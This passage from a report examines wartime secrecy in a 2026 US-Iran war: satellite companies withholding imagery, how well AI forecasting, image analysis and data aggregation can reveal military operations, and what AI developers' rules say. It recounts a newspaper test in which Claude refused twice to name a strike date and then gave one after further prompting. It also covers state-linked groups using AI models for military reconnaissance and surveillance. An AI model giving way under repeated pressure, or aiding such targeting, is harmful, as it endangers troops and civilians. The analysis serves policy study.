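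That would make it clear who was responsible, but it could also make restrictions more common. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs fear that such a plan would give officials more control over what the companies sell to other customers.

### What outsiders could no longer check

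On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was involved. Foreign reporters could not reach the site, and Iran had cut most of the country's communications with the outside world.

GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how investigators at the New York Times, the Washington Post, the BBC and Bellingcat combined public satellite images and videos. The satellite images showed that a precision weapon had hit the school and that several strikes had hit the military base next to it. To help identify the weapon, Bellingcat compared footage from Minab with footage of an American Tomahawk cruise missile flying over Tehran. The journalists concluded that the United States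 had probably fired the missile. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that open sources were "not the place to determine what did or did not happen". News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion as the journalists.

The investigators got their pictures in time because Planet's first delay did not apply to Iran. If the 14-day rule had been in force on 28 February, they would have waited until the middle of March. Under the April policy, they might have waited until July, unless Planet had decided that the public interest justified an early release of evidence against its largest customer.

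Even a short delay can matter in such a dispute. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most, because governments are still arguing over what happened. But Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, told GIJN that a two-week delay mainly makes investigators less certain at first, and that older pictures still help them work out where a video was filmed.

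Investigators found substitutes for some of the missing images. Airbus, the European aerospace company, sold single high-resolution pictures for a few hundred dollars. Bellingcat used a tool that detects damage in free radar data from the Sentinel-1 satellites. For New Lines Magazine, Chris Osieck and colleagues studied Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran. They used data from weather and science satellites to model the smoke and wind, and matched the results with videos from social media.

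These methods take more work and often show less. Ballinger's tool for tracking destruction in Gaza uses European images and sharper American ones. Without the American images, it is harder to tell what kind of building was destroyed or what weapon was used, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). Planet's daily pictures had also helped researchers notice events they were not looking for. Nobody can count the stories reporters missed without them, but several told CJR about stories they would have pursued, including unreported damage to American equipment.

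### The damage that Iran had photographed

The restrictions did not keep the damage to American bases secret, because Iran published pictures of it. In May the Washington Post reported that Iranian attacks had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites since the war began, far more than the government had acknowledged.

The Post's reporters started with 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published. They identified the location in each one, then compared it with lower-resolution pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites and, where they could, with high-resolution pictures from Planet. They confirmed 109 of the images and left out the other 19 because the comparison was inconclusive. They found no sign that Iran had altered any of the images. A separate search of Planet's older images found ten damaged structures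 that did not appear in the Iranian ones. The final count was 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment.

The method tends to undercount damage, because the reporters' evidence ended on 14 April and, when they had no high-resolution picture, they counted a single structure even if the Iranian image seemed to show several hits. But the number of damaged buildings doesn't measure military loss, since commanders had moved most personnel out of range at the start of the war and some of the buildings may have been empty. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the images, said that US forces may also have let some missiles through to save interceptors. He and other experts did not think the attacks had done much to limit the American bombing campaign. A military spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive, but gave no specifics and said that fuller context would have to wait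 until the war ended.

Iran was publishing sharp images of the American bases it had hit, so it could check its own results without Planet. Evan Hill, a Post reporter, told CJR that the work had shown him what Iran had access to, and that its targeting was "actually quite good". American readers had to rely on Iranian images and a European science programme to learn what had happened to the bases.

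### Did withholding the images protect anyone?

The best argument for the restrictions applies to targets that move. A parked aircraft or a missile battery may be somewhere else by tomorrow, so a picture a few hours old could be very useful to an Iranian planner. Iran has one high-resolution imaging satellite, Khayyam, which cannot photograph the same base nearly as often as Planet's fleet can. The argument is weaker for barracks and other buildings that stay in place, because Iran already had detailed intelligence on fixed American sites before the war, as Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told the Post.

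It is less clear that Iran used such pictures from American companies. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* argues that Iran aimed its missiles and drones using images from China and Russia, as well as commercial images, some of which China had bought and passed on. Much of the argument rests on claims that the article calls "highly likely". CJR reported in May that it had found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American satellite vendor. Both could be right if the commercial images came from companies outside the United States. American images could also have reached Iran through a middleman without leaving much trace.

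Planet's restrictions could only help if Iran had no good replacement for its images. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that after the American companies stopped, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. The Chinese company MizarVision also kept publishing images of American forces. Substitutes may still be slower, less frequent or more expensive, so withholding the American pictures could have hindered Iran to some degree. Comparing Iran's accuracy before and after 9 March would help to show how much, but the Post's total does not separate the two periods.

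Some critics of the indefinite hold do not object to a delay. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told CJR that nobody should want adversaries to use commercial pictures for targeting. He thought a two-week delay solved that problem and doubted an indefinite hold added anything. He guessed that officials disliked the embarrassing things open sources had revealed. Samson likewise thought the hold affected the American public's understanding of the war more than it affected the battlefield.

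Lair's two weeks may not always be enough. In late March, while Planet's 14-day delay was in force, an Iranian attack hit an American E-3 radar aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The Post found from satellite images that crews had repeatedly parked it in the same place on an unprotected taxiway. Although a single two-week-old picture reveals little about where an aircraft is now, a series of them can show where crews usually park it. This is a reason to delay pictures of particular airfields for longer, but it gives little reason to withhold pictures of most of the Middle East.

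The strongest evidence that the restrictions went too far is that they included Gaza and southern Lebanon, where Israel was fighting and the United States had no acknowledged bases. Iran would have learned little about American troops from pictures of these places, but aid groups could have used them to see which neighbourhoods were still standing. The timing of the restrictions is more ambiguous. Planet's first delay came within days of the CNN and New York Times reports on damaged American sites, which fits an attempt to avoid embarrassment. It also fits an attempt to stop Iran from checking whether its missiles had hit, the same concern that led Israel's censor to restrict pictures of impact sites. Iran's own images make the second explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

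In the trade publication SpaceNews, the commentator Kelevitch argued that shutter control had worked, and that this should worry the imagery industry more than anyone. The government did get American pictures off the market without using its legal power, but it is much less certain that this made American troops safer. A later article, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026), described how governments in the region have been looking for satellites that Washington cannot switch off. The United Arab Emirates already has five radar satellites, built with a Finnish company. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact in August with Turkey and Pakistan, which both operate imaging satellites. Kelevitch doubts that either Gulf state is truly independent, because both still rely on foreign technology or partners. But if more countries can take or buy their own pictures, a future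 American request to withhold images will hide less from an enemy, while customers who depend on American companies will still lose access.

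## How much can AI work out about a coming operation from public sources?

Withholding one company's satellite pictures protects an operation only if opponents cannot work out the same facts from other sources. AI could help them work out those facts. A chatbot can guess the date of an attack from the news, image-recognition software can find aircraft and ships in satellite pictures, and a larger system can monitor many sources at once and flag unusual activity. These abilities use different data and fail for different reasons, so a system that predicts the right day may still fail to locate the aircraft.

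### Guessing the date of the Iran strikes

On 25 February 2026, three days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, The Jerusalem Post published a test of four chatbots. It asked Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to consider all the factors and "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran". It then pressed each one for a narrower answer.

The chatbots had plenty of public material. On 19 February President Trump had given Iran about 10 to 15 days to make a deal, which put his deadline between 1 and 6 March. American forces were gathering in the region, and negotiators were due to meet in Geneva on 26 February. But Reuters had quoted a senior American official as saying that the last of the forces would not be in place until mid-March.

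| Chatbot | First answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to name a date | 7 or 8 March |
| Gemini | A list of diplomatic events to watch, with no date | Between the evening of 4 March and the evening of 6 March |
| Grok | 28 February, depending on the Geneva talks | 28 February again, with more caveats |
| ChatGPT | 1 March, with a period of danger lasting until 6 March | 3 March |

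The Post concluded that the harder it pushed, the more specific the answers became, although the situation itself was no clearer. This fits Claude and Gemini well. Claude refused twice, warning that any specific date would be made up, then offered scenarios with probabilities, and picked a weekend after one more prompt. Gemini went from a list of events to a 48-hour window, and added that the attack would "almost certainly" begin at night. The conclusion fits ChatGPT and Grok less well, because ChatGPT named a single day from the start and later switched to another, while Grok repeated its date more cautiously.

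The newspaper did not control the test tightly. Gemini and ChatGPT gave their later answers after longer research runs, and Grok's second answer came from a trial version, Grok 4.20, that reportedly ran four agents at once. The effect of pressure is therefore hard to separate from the effect of more searching. Still, Claude's answers should concern any company that wants its assistant to withhold dates, because a refusal that gives way after a few more messages protects very little, although Claude was withholding only a guess in this case.

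When the attack began on 28 February, people on the social media platform X shared Grok's answer as a successful prediction. The Jerusalem Post countered that the answer was a guess that turned out to be right. It added that the story had a ready audience because Grok is closely tied to X and Elon Musk owns both.

Across both rounds, the four chatbots named eight different days. The chance of at least one match was therefore roughly 47%, or 8 in 17. This estimate assumes that the attack had to come between 26 February, the day after the test appeared, and 14 March, about when the American build-up was supposed to be complete, and that each of those 17 days was equally likely.

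The figure depends on several choices. Grok alone, which named one day, had about a 6% chance of being right. Counting only the dates from the first round, 28 February and 1 March, gives about 12%. Using all eight days but a 30-day period would give 27%. But the days around Trump's deadline probably deserved more weight than the rest, and the chatbots had named five of those six days, which would raise the figure above 47%. Counting all four chatbots makes most sense, because nobody had singled out Grok beforehand and people would have shared whichever answer turned out to be right.

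Luck would produce a match like Grok's about half the time, so the match is hardly any evidence of skill, though it doesn't prove that Grok has none. To test for skill, someone would have to record the dates that a chatbot gives in many crises, including those that end without an attack. The Post's prompt presupposed an attack, which discouraged the answer that there would be none.

Reuters, as quoted in the Post's follow-up, cited an Israeli defence official who said planners had set the date weeks in advance. Claude had told the newspaper that even the decision-makers did not know the date yet, which was apparently wrong, unless Trump was still undecided about going ahead. The public statement about mid-March also pointed to a later date than the real one, whether or not the official who made it meant to mislead anyone. An assistant that relies on public statements will repeat whatever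 is false in them.

An Iranian planner who read all four answers on 25 February would have learned that an attack might come at almost any time in the next week and a half. Iran already knew nearly as much from Trump's deadline. A planner who trusted the majority would have expected no attack before March. The answers could also have done harm by being wrong. The OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, classes the test as a hazard because people might misinterpret or misuse the invented dates, leading to misinformation or escalation, but it does not mention the risk of helping an enemy.

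### How well language models forecast events

Studies with many questions give a better measure of forecasting ability, but they are hard to run fairly. If a language model's training text includes reports of how a crisis ended, a test about that crisis measures memory instead of foresight. Telling the model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not reliably solve this, according to earlier research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026). The review *AI forecasting in 2026* gives leaked information about outcomes as a reason to distrust papers in which AI beat the best human forecasters on questions that were already settled.

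Li and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using the Iran war, which began after developers had finished training the models. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions that later events could settle. For each moment they gave the models only news articles dated before it, starting with 158 articles for 27 February.

On the eve of the attack, the researchers asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iran directly. The models generally answered that it was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the deployment had grown so large that Trump could hardly withdraw it without losing credibility. The researchers then asked separately whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave much more weight than Claude to reports of progress in Geneva, and so rated diplomacy as more likely.

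The models' answers identified the danger a day ahead, but so did many of the news articles they used. The question about strikes also had no deadline, so a model could answer it correctly without predicting whether the attack would come the next day or in April.

Some later news also seems to have reached the models. One answer in the paper for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the paper's timeline dates to 3 March. News sites often update a story under its original date, which may explain this. One question for 27 February also mentions the announcement of Operation Epic Fury, the name of the operation that began the next day. The researchers asked each question separately, so this hint need not have affected the other answers, but the test did not exclude later information as fully as they intended.

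Li and colleagues found that the models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones involving many actors. The date of an attack depends on both logistics and politics. Ships and aircraft have to arrive first, and a model may reason well about that, but a president can then wait weeks or cancel the attack.

Larger tests show rapid improvement. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017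 points ahead of the best models. An early version of Grok 4.20, the model behind the Post's second Grok answer, scored 0.102, compared with 0.117 for a Claude model released a year earlier.

By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar websites, which often concern unusual, one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

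The forecasting website Metaculus avoided that weakness by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots answered 99 of the same questions. The bots finished 1.25 points behind on the site's scale, a gap that could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had been 20 points behind. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. The bots did worst on multiple-choice questions, the type most like picking a date, but there were only nine of those. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver, so the result may not apply to secret military plans.

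The best forecasting systems also do more than a chatbot does in a single reply. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes them as ordinary frontier models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. Someone who types one question into a chatbot gets less than this, though a person with modest programming skills could come closer.

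*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) compared models' forecasts with and without added news and found that the news improved accuracy in some subjects and reduced it in others. Sometimes the models gave too much weight to rumours or to the latest report. Both mistakes are likely in the days before a war, when rumours are common and the latest report may be a deliberate leak.

Some of AI's apparent forecasting skill may come from copying market prices. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price when they answer market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none clearly beat the price it was given. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast, but where insiders have bet on an operation, an accurate forecast may reflect their bets more than the model's reasoning.

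A forecast can be excellent without identifying the day of an attack. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 70% chance of an attack within the next 14 days but has no reason to prefer one day over another. Each day then gets 5%. This forecast could score well on a benchmark and help a family decide whether to leave the city, but it would barely help an air-defence crew decide which night to be ready. So far, AI has shown much more skill at the broad judgements that voters and residents need than at the details that would spoil a surprise. The companies have released stronger models since the February and March tests, so those results probably understate what assistants can do now, but nobody has shown that the improvement extends to predicting secret dates.

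### Finding forces in satellite pictures

A forecaster has to predict a decision to name the day of an attack, but a satellite can photograph an aircraft that is already on a runway. MizarVision, the Chinese company that kept publishing images while Planet Labs withheld its own, owns no satellites and uses AI to find and label military equipment in satellite pictures.

The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal described the company's posts on X in the days around the attack. On 27 February, about a day before the first strikes, the company reported seven American F-22 fighters parked at Ovda, an Israeli air base, and four more on the runway. Other posts showed seven E-3 radar aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia and followed an aircraft carrier after it left Crete. On 28 February, the company showed the positions of Patriot air-defence batteries around al-Udeid in Qatar, the largest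 American base in the Middle East.

According to FlightGlobal, this work used to require many trained analysts, but AI can now search thousands of photographs for valuable equipment and report where and when it appeared. The accuracy of the results is hard to judge because FlightGlobal gives no figure for how often MizarVision's labels are wrong. An independent check would need photographs of places where someone already knew what was on the ground, including any decoys.

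The age of a picture may matter more than how fast software can label it. MizarVision does not say where it gets its images. A person in China's private defence industry told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*) that the company analyses publicly available Western pictures but has no real-time access to American sources. An American researcher thought the company was also buying many images from China's Jilin satellites. Planet said it had checked the wartime posts and found none of its pictures in them, and Vantor said it sells nothing to Chinese customers.

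The company also has reasons to exaggerate. It holds a certificate that firms need to supply the Chinese military, and its website boasts that it followed the American build-up before the Maduro raid "months in advance". Yet analysts told the Inquirer that the raid caught Beijing off guard. Both accounts could be true, because a firm can see ships gather without knowing which night their commanders will act. A second Chinese firm, Jing'an Technology, published what it said was a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers during the first strikes on Iran. American officials and former analysts doubted that such firms could intercept these communications, and the company later deleted the recording.

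Iran attacked several of the places in MizarVision's posts, but FlightGlobal cautions that it is unclear whether Iran used the pictures. The Inquirer found American officials and intelligence experts divided over whether such companies were a real threat. The harm depends on what the pictures added beyond what Iran could have learned about as easily without them. As with Planet's pictures, they probably added little for a fixed base like al-Udeid and could have added more for a missile battery that crews had just moved.

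Such an effect is hard to trace, as with the E-3 that Iran hit at Prince Sultan in late March. MizarVision had counted seven of these aircraft there a month earlier, but Iran had many other chances to notice where crews usually parked them. Iran may also have had better help, since the Washington Post had reported that Russia was giving it targeting information. Asked about foreign help for Iran, Hegseth said that American commanders knew of it and "ultimately we move things around".

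The US government publicly took a firmer view of the harm. On 8 May 2026, it sanctioned several companies, in part for supplying satellite images that enabled Iran's strikes on American forces, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It accused one Chinese firm, The Earth Eye, of providing images to Iran, and another, Chang Guang, of photographing American and allied bases at Iran's request. It accused MizarVision only of having "published open-source images detailing U.S. military activity".

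Even so, the department put MizarVision in the same legal category as The Earth Eye, for providing Iran with services or other help related to arms. In effect, it treated publishing pictures for anyone to see as helping Iran. The fact sheet gives no example of an Iranian strike that relied on a MizarVision picture, and the government did not have to prove one in court before imposing the sanctions. The sanctions are good evidence of what Washington is willing to punish, but much weaker evidence that Iran used the pictures to guide missiles.

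An AI assistant that identifies the aircraft in a user's uploaded picture does part of MizarVision's work. The user still has to find a recent picture of the right place, which is often the expensive part. Neither MizarVision's posts nor the sanctions show how well a general-purpose assistant would do this, because MizarVision built its tools for this work and focuses them on the American military.

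### Watching many sources at once

A single count of aircraft means little to someone who does not know how many are usually there, so warning systems look for changes over time. The best-documented example, Raven Sentry, predates today's chatbots. Intelligence officers in Afghanistan started work on this AI system in 2019, as American troops were leaving. It was meant to predict insurgent attacks on provincial and district government centres. Spahr (2024), an American colonel who took part in the project, describes it in *Raven Sentry*.

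Raven Sentry used only unclassified material, including commercial satellite pictures, news reports and social media posts. This was partly because the hired engineers had no security clearances and partly because the officers wanted to share the results with Afghan forces. The system began operating full-time in October 2020, when analysts judged it about 70% accurate. In tests involving more than 41 insurgent attacks or similar events, it usually gave over 48 hours' warning. The war's end in August 2021 stopped the experiment.

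Its warnings were fairly broad. One was for a likely insurgent attack on the provincial centre in Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July. Analysts treated each warning as a reason to look more closely at a place, and compared the warning with other intelligence before acting. Spahr says that the early predictions were hard to understand and occasionally wrong.

Spahr doesn't explain how the analysts arrived at 70%, and the team deliberately accepted some false alarms to miss fewer attacks. False alarms can matter a great deal. Suppose insurgents attack a town in 5 weeks out of 100. If a system catches 70% of the attacks but also raises the alarm in 19 of the 95 quiet weeks, only about one in six of its warnings will be right. That might still be good enough for a commander choosing where to send a drone, but not for a mayor deciding whether to evacuate.

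Raven Sentry also had an unusually predictable opponent. Some attacks happened in the same places, and at the same time of year, as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s, and the team had 18 years of data from its own war. The United States has attacked Iran too rarely to leave a record like that, and its planners know that people are watching. When it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Pentagon sent one group of B-2 bombers west over the Pacific to mislead people who track flights online. According to FlightGlobal, the real strike force was flying east over the Atlantic. A computer that tracked only the Pacific flights could have been misled too, and sooner than a person.

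Raven Sentry needed a team of engineers and analysts. By 2026, one person could combine a similar range of public data in a weekend, at least after the event. Bilawal Sidhu, a former Google product manager, rebuilt the opening of the Iran war on a three-dimensional globe. He says in the listing for his talk at the AWE technology conference, *Building a 4D God's Eye View* (2026), that when the strikes started, he told his AI agents to save every public data feed they could find before it disappeared. By Sunday he had a replay showing airliners changing course, GPS jamming worsening, satellites passing overhead and ships leaving the Strait of Hormuz.

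In a later video about military targeting software, transcribed in YouTLDR's *Palantir's AI Targeting System Running the Iran War* (2026), Sidhu said that one or two layers of data are "only so interesting" and that the value comes from combining them. This is the aggregation effect, and his replay shows how cheap combining data has become. He noted that flight and satellite tracks are effectively free, while ship tracks cost more.

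But Sidhu's agents began collecting data after the attack had started, and he already knew what had happened. Much of what the replay shows, such as the diverted airliners, was a reaction to the strikes. Bit Rebels' *Ex-Google PM Builds Real-Time God’s Eye To Track Iran In 4D* emphasizes the satellites that were over the target area beforehand. They may be weaker evidence than they seem, because imaging satellites follow regular orbits and pass over Iran on quiet days too. To show that the public data contained a warning, someone would have to run the same system on data from ordinary weeks, without knowing what came next, and count the false alarms.

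Bit Rebels also describes practical limits. Ships can broadcast false positions, and public data can arrive late. A newly ordered satellite picture can cost from a few thousand to tens of thousands of dollars, and checking a conclusion properly may take hours or days. If an operation is two hours away, the check could come too late to be useful.

Some American officials nevertheless worry about what AI could learn from the routine movements of troops and supplies. In October 2026, officials from US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and equipment around the world, spoke anonymously to the news site DefenseScoop. *U.S. military building resilience against emerging OPSEC risks from automated surveillance networks* (2026) reports their concern about the networks of cameras that read car number plates in American towns. One official was not very worried about a camera recording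 a single plate, since there are so many vehicles on the road, but feared that AI might connect the plate to a military movement and reveal its "intent and timing".

Of all these sources, the officials come closest to claiming that AI can reveal when an operation will happen. But they described a risk and gave no example of an enemy working out the timing of a real movement this way. They know more about their vulnerabilities than outsiders do, but they also had reason to stress them, because they were calling for new policies to make such data harder to exploit.

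Police forces, businesses and neighbourhood associations hold much of the camera data, and it is not public, so an opponent might have to buy or steal it. An AI company could not prevent that by telling its assistant to avoid predicting attacks. The assistant could still face a difficult request if someone uploaded stolen records and asked what they meant. AI companies have already banned some accounts for military reconnaissance.

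## What do AI companies' rules say today?

What an assistant does with stolen number-plate records depends largely on how its developer trained it. Developers publish some of their rules, usually in one document about how the model should behave and another about what customers may use it for. OpenAI's rules are among the most detailed, but its rule on dangerous information does not mention troop movements, targets or strike times. These fall under more general clauses, which do not all lead to the same answer.

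### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. One value is to minimise harm, which includes considering the foreseeable consequences of an action, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant that reveals when a raid will start could cause a pilot's death or help a family escape, and this value alone does not determine how to weigh those outcomes.

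In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI left its red lines unchanged, but its explanation of what the highest-ranking rules are for now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking the law. The new explanation applies slightly less well to imminent military operations, since the main danger of leaking a strike time is physical harm.

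OpenAI (2025) ranked its rules in the version of 27 October 2025. Users and business customers cannot override the highest, called root rules. One of these forbids "information hazards", which include "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could hurt people. This ban does not obviously cover the hour of an air strike, because a time is not an actionable step. A more relevant sentence in the rule tells the assistant to give neutral facts, without "strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm", when information has both harmful and legitimate uses. A conclusion that troops will land on an island at first light on Friday could count as a strategic insight, but so could much of what newspapers print about any war.

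OpenAI's red lines also rule out helping with acts of violence, such as war crimes and terrorism. They do not settle whether an assistant should withhold details of an imminent operation either, because an air-defence crew that fires on attacking aircraft is usually acting lawfully.

The rules are hardest to apply when the person asking lives near a target. One of OpenAI's root rules is that the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, and the company also promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. If the strike time is an information hazard, that rule conflicts with the root rule on information hazards, and OpenAI wants the model to "default to inaction" when root rules conflict. The assistant would probably withhold the time, but it could still explain how to find a shelter.

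Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should not provide private or sensitive information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". This would protect a pilot's home address but not a squadron's location, because the rule covers only individuals. The aggregation effect is a reason to treat squadrons the same way, much as the British committee's Secretary treated the gaps in air-base fences.

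OpenAI is more permissive about restricted material that users supply themselves. The assistant may translate, summarise or analyse it, because the user already has the material and a new version adds little to what they could have learned anyway with similar effort. The assistant may not fetch restricted material from a link or infer missing parts. Even if a leaked movement order counts as restricted, the assistant could translate it, but it should not work out which airfield a blacked-out line refers to.

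The stolen number-plate records fall between these cases. Sorting them by date only rearranges what the user already has, but working out which vehicles form a convoy and where it is going adds the information an opponent would most want.

The assistant is also supposed to pay little attention to who is asking. It should refuse users who reveal an illicit purpose, but if the purpose is unclear it should usually assume good intentions, and it should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant calculates the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who simply asks for it, but not for a user who says they want to buy enough explosives to build it. An intelligence officer could easily leave out the purpose. Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 version adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people intend.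 This might make a hostile purpose easier to notice.

### What OpenAI would tell its users

A government could try to restrict answers by law. OpenAI wants its models to follow local law unless that would cross the company's red lines. But if a law makes a model omit something that the Model Spec would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. For example, an assistant that followed Ukraine's article 114-2 would have to say that it had left out the positions of Ukrainian forces, whereas Israeli news organisations have to hide the censor's cuts.

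Such a notice reveals little if it appears whenever anyone asks about Ukrainian positions. But if it suddenly appeared one evening on questions about a single port, it could warn the enemy that something was about to happen there.

The duty to give notice applies to legal requirements, so it might not cover a voluntary request like the one Planet received. OpenAI also promises to be open about significant changes to how ChatGPT behaves, especially those that could affect fundamental human rights. But it keeps some detailed policies confidential because describing dangerous information can itself be dangerous, as with the Office of Censorship's note about uranium.

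Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the assistant should normally avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. It also should not mislead users by quietly following such instructions, unless they are explicitly marked as confidential. The rules therefore seem to allow a secret list of military subjects to avoid, although such a list would be hard to reconcile with the promise of openness.

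Models do not always follow the published rules. OpenAI tested its models' compliance with the Model Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. These scores cover the Model Spec as a whole, so they do not show how often a model would mishandle a military question.

### Rules about the user's purpose

Usage policies govern what customers do with a model, so whether a question is allowed can depend on who asks it. In a copy dated 3 October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". An Iranian officer looking for American strike dates would break this rule, but a worried resident asking the same question would not. The policy also prohibited real-money gambling, which may cover someone who wants help betting on an attack.

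Such rules are hard to enforce while a model is writing an answer. OpenAI acknowledges that many violations depend on what people do with the output afterwards, and says it handles them mainly outside the model. It monitors accounts and bans some of them.

### Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, on subjects such as weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure, and leaves most other cases to Claude's judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to consider how likely and how severe a harm is, and how much its help adds to what is freely available. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might send a given message and choose the best response to the whole group.

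Under this approach, an assistant would probably give a general answer to "Will there be a strike this week?", because most people who ask are worried or curious and the news is full of forecasts. It would probably withhold the current position of a mobile missile battery, because few residents need it and one hostile reader could use it to kill the crew. But judgement can be inconsistent. For example, Claude refused to give The Jerusalem Post a date and later gave one.

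Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what it discusses. Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits tracking people's locations without their consent and has listed battlefield management as an example of prohibited use.

The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI also forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Google may make exceptions for educational or documentary purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. A reporter checking whether a government is preparing for war could reasonably rely on those exceptions. The January 2025 policy of xAI, which makes Grok, leaves much more room for interpretation. It tells users to obey the law and not to do critical harm to human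 life.

Meta addresses military use more directly. Its policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibits use for military, warfare or espionage. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Meta can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer. That same month, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model to gather and process military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the model.

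### The Chinese rules

Chinese developers such as Moonshot (maker of Kimi) and Alibaba (maker of Qwen) must follow state rules as well as their own. Measures in force since August 2023 bar generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China from producing content that endangers national security. Under a 2024 technical document, developers should keep a set of questions that a model should refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of those tested.

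China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers secrets about the activities of the armed forces. It requires network operators to stop the spread of suspected secrets and report them. The wording fits users' posts better than a model's answers, but a developer that had to satisfy the authorities would have good reason to be cautious about both.

These rules protect China's own secrets, and they did not stop MizarVision from publishing the positions of American forces. They also have limited reach abroad, because Moonshot and Alibaba have released many of their models for anyone to download. A user in another country can run one without offering a public service in China, though the model may still refuse some questions because of its training.

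### Accounts that developers have caught

Developers have found several groups using their models for military research. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that a group linked to Russian military intelligence had asked about satellite communications and radar imaging. Microsoft thought the questions might relate to operations in Ukraine, and OpenAI closed the accounts. In January 2025 Google reported that Chinese groups had used Gemini to research the US military and that North Korean groups had used it to research the South Korean military. Google found that Gemini had helped such groups work faster but had not given them new abilities.

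In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a user apparently linked to the Chinese government had asked for help planning a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. OpenAI banned the account. The same method could be used to track soldiers. It applies the aggregation effect to people's movements, and is similar to what officials at US Transportation Command feared from number-plate cameras.

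OpenAI has also published several reports on propaganda in 2026. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI had banned. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel. In October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign and an Iranian one.

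The military cases involved research into technology, organisations and possible targets for hacking. None involved a user obtaining the date or place of an imminent operation from an assistant. That is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because developers can report only what they notice. Investigators can often recognise a known hacking group from its repeated activity, but an air-defence officer who opens a new account and asks one question leaves very little activity to recognise. Banning the account would also come too late if the officer already had the answer.

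### Different terms for the military

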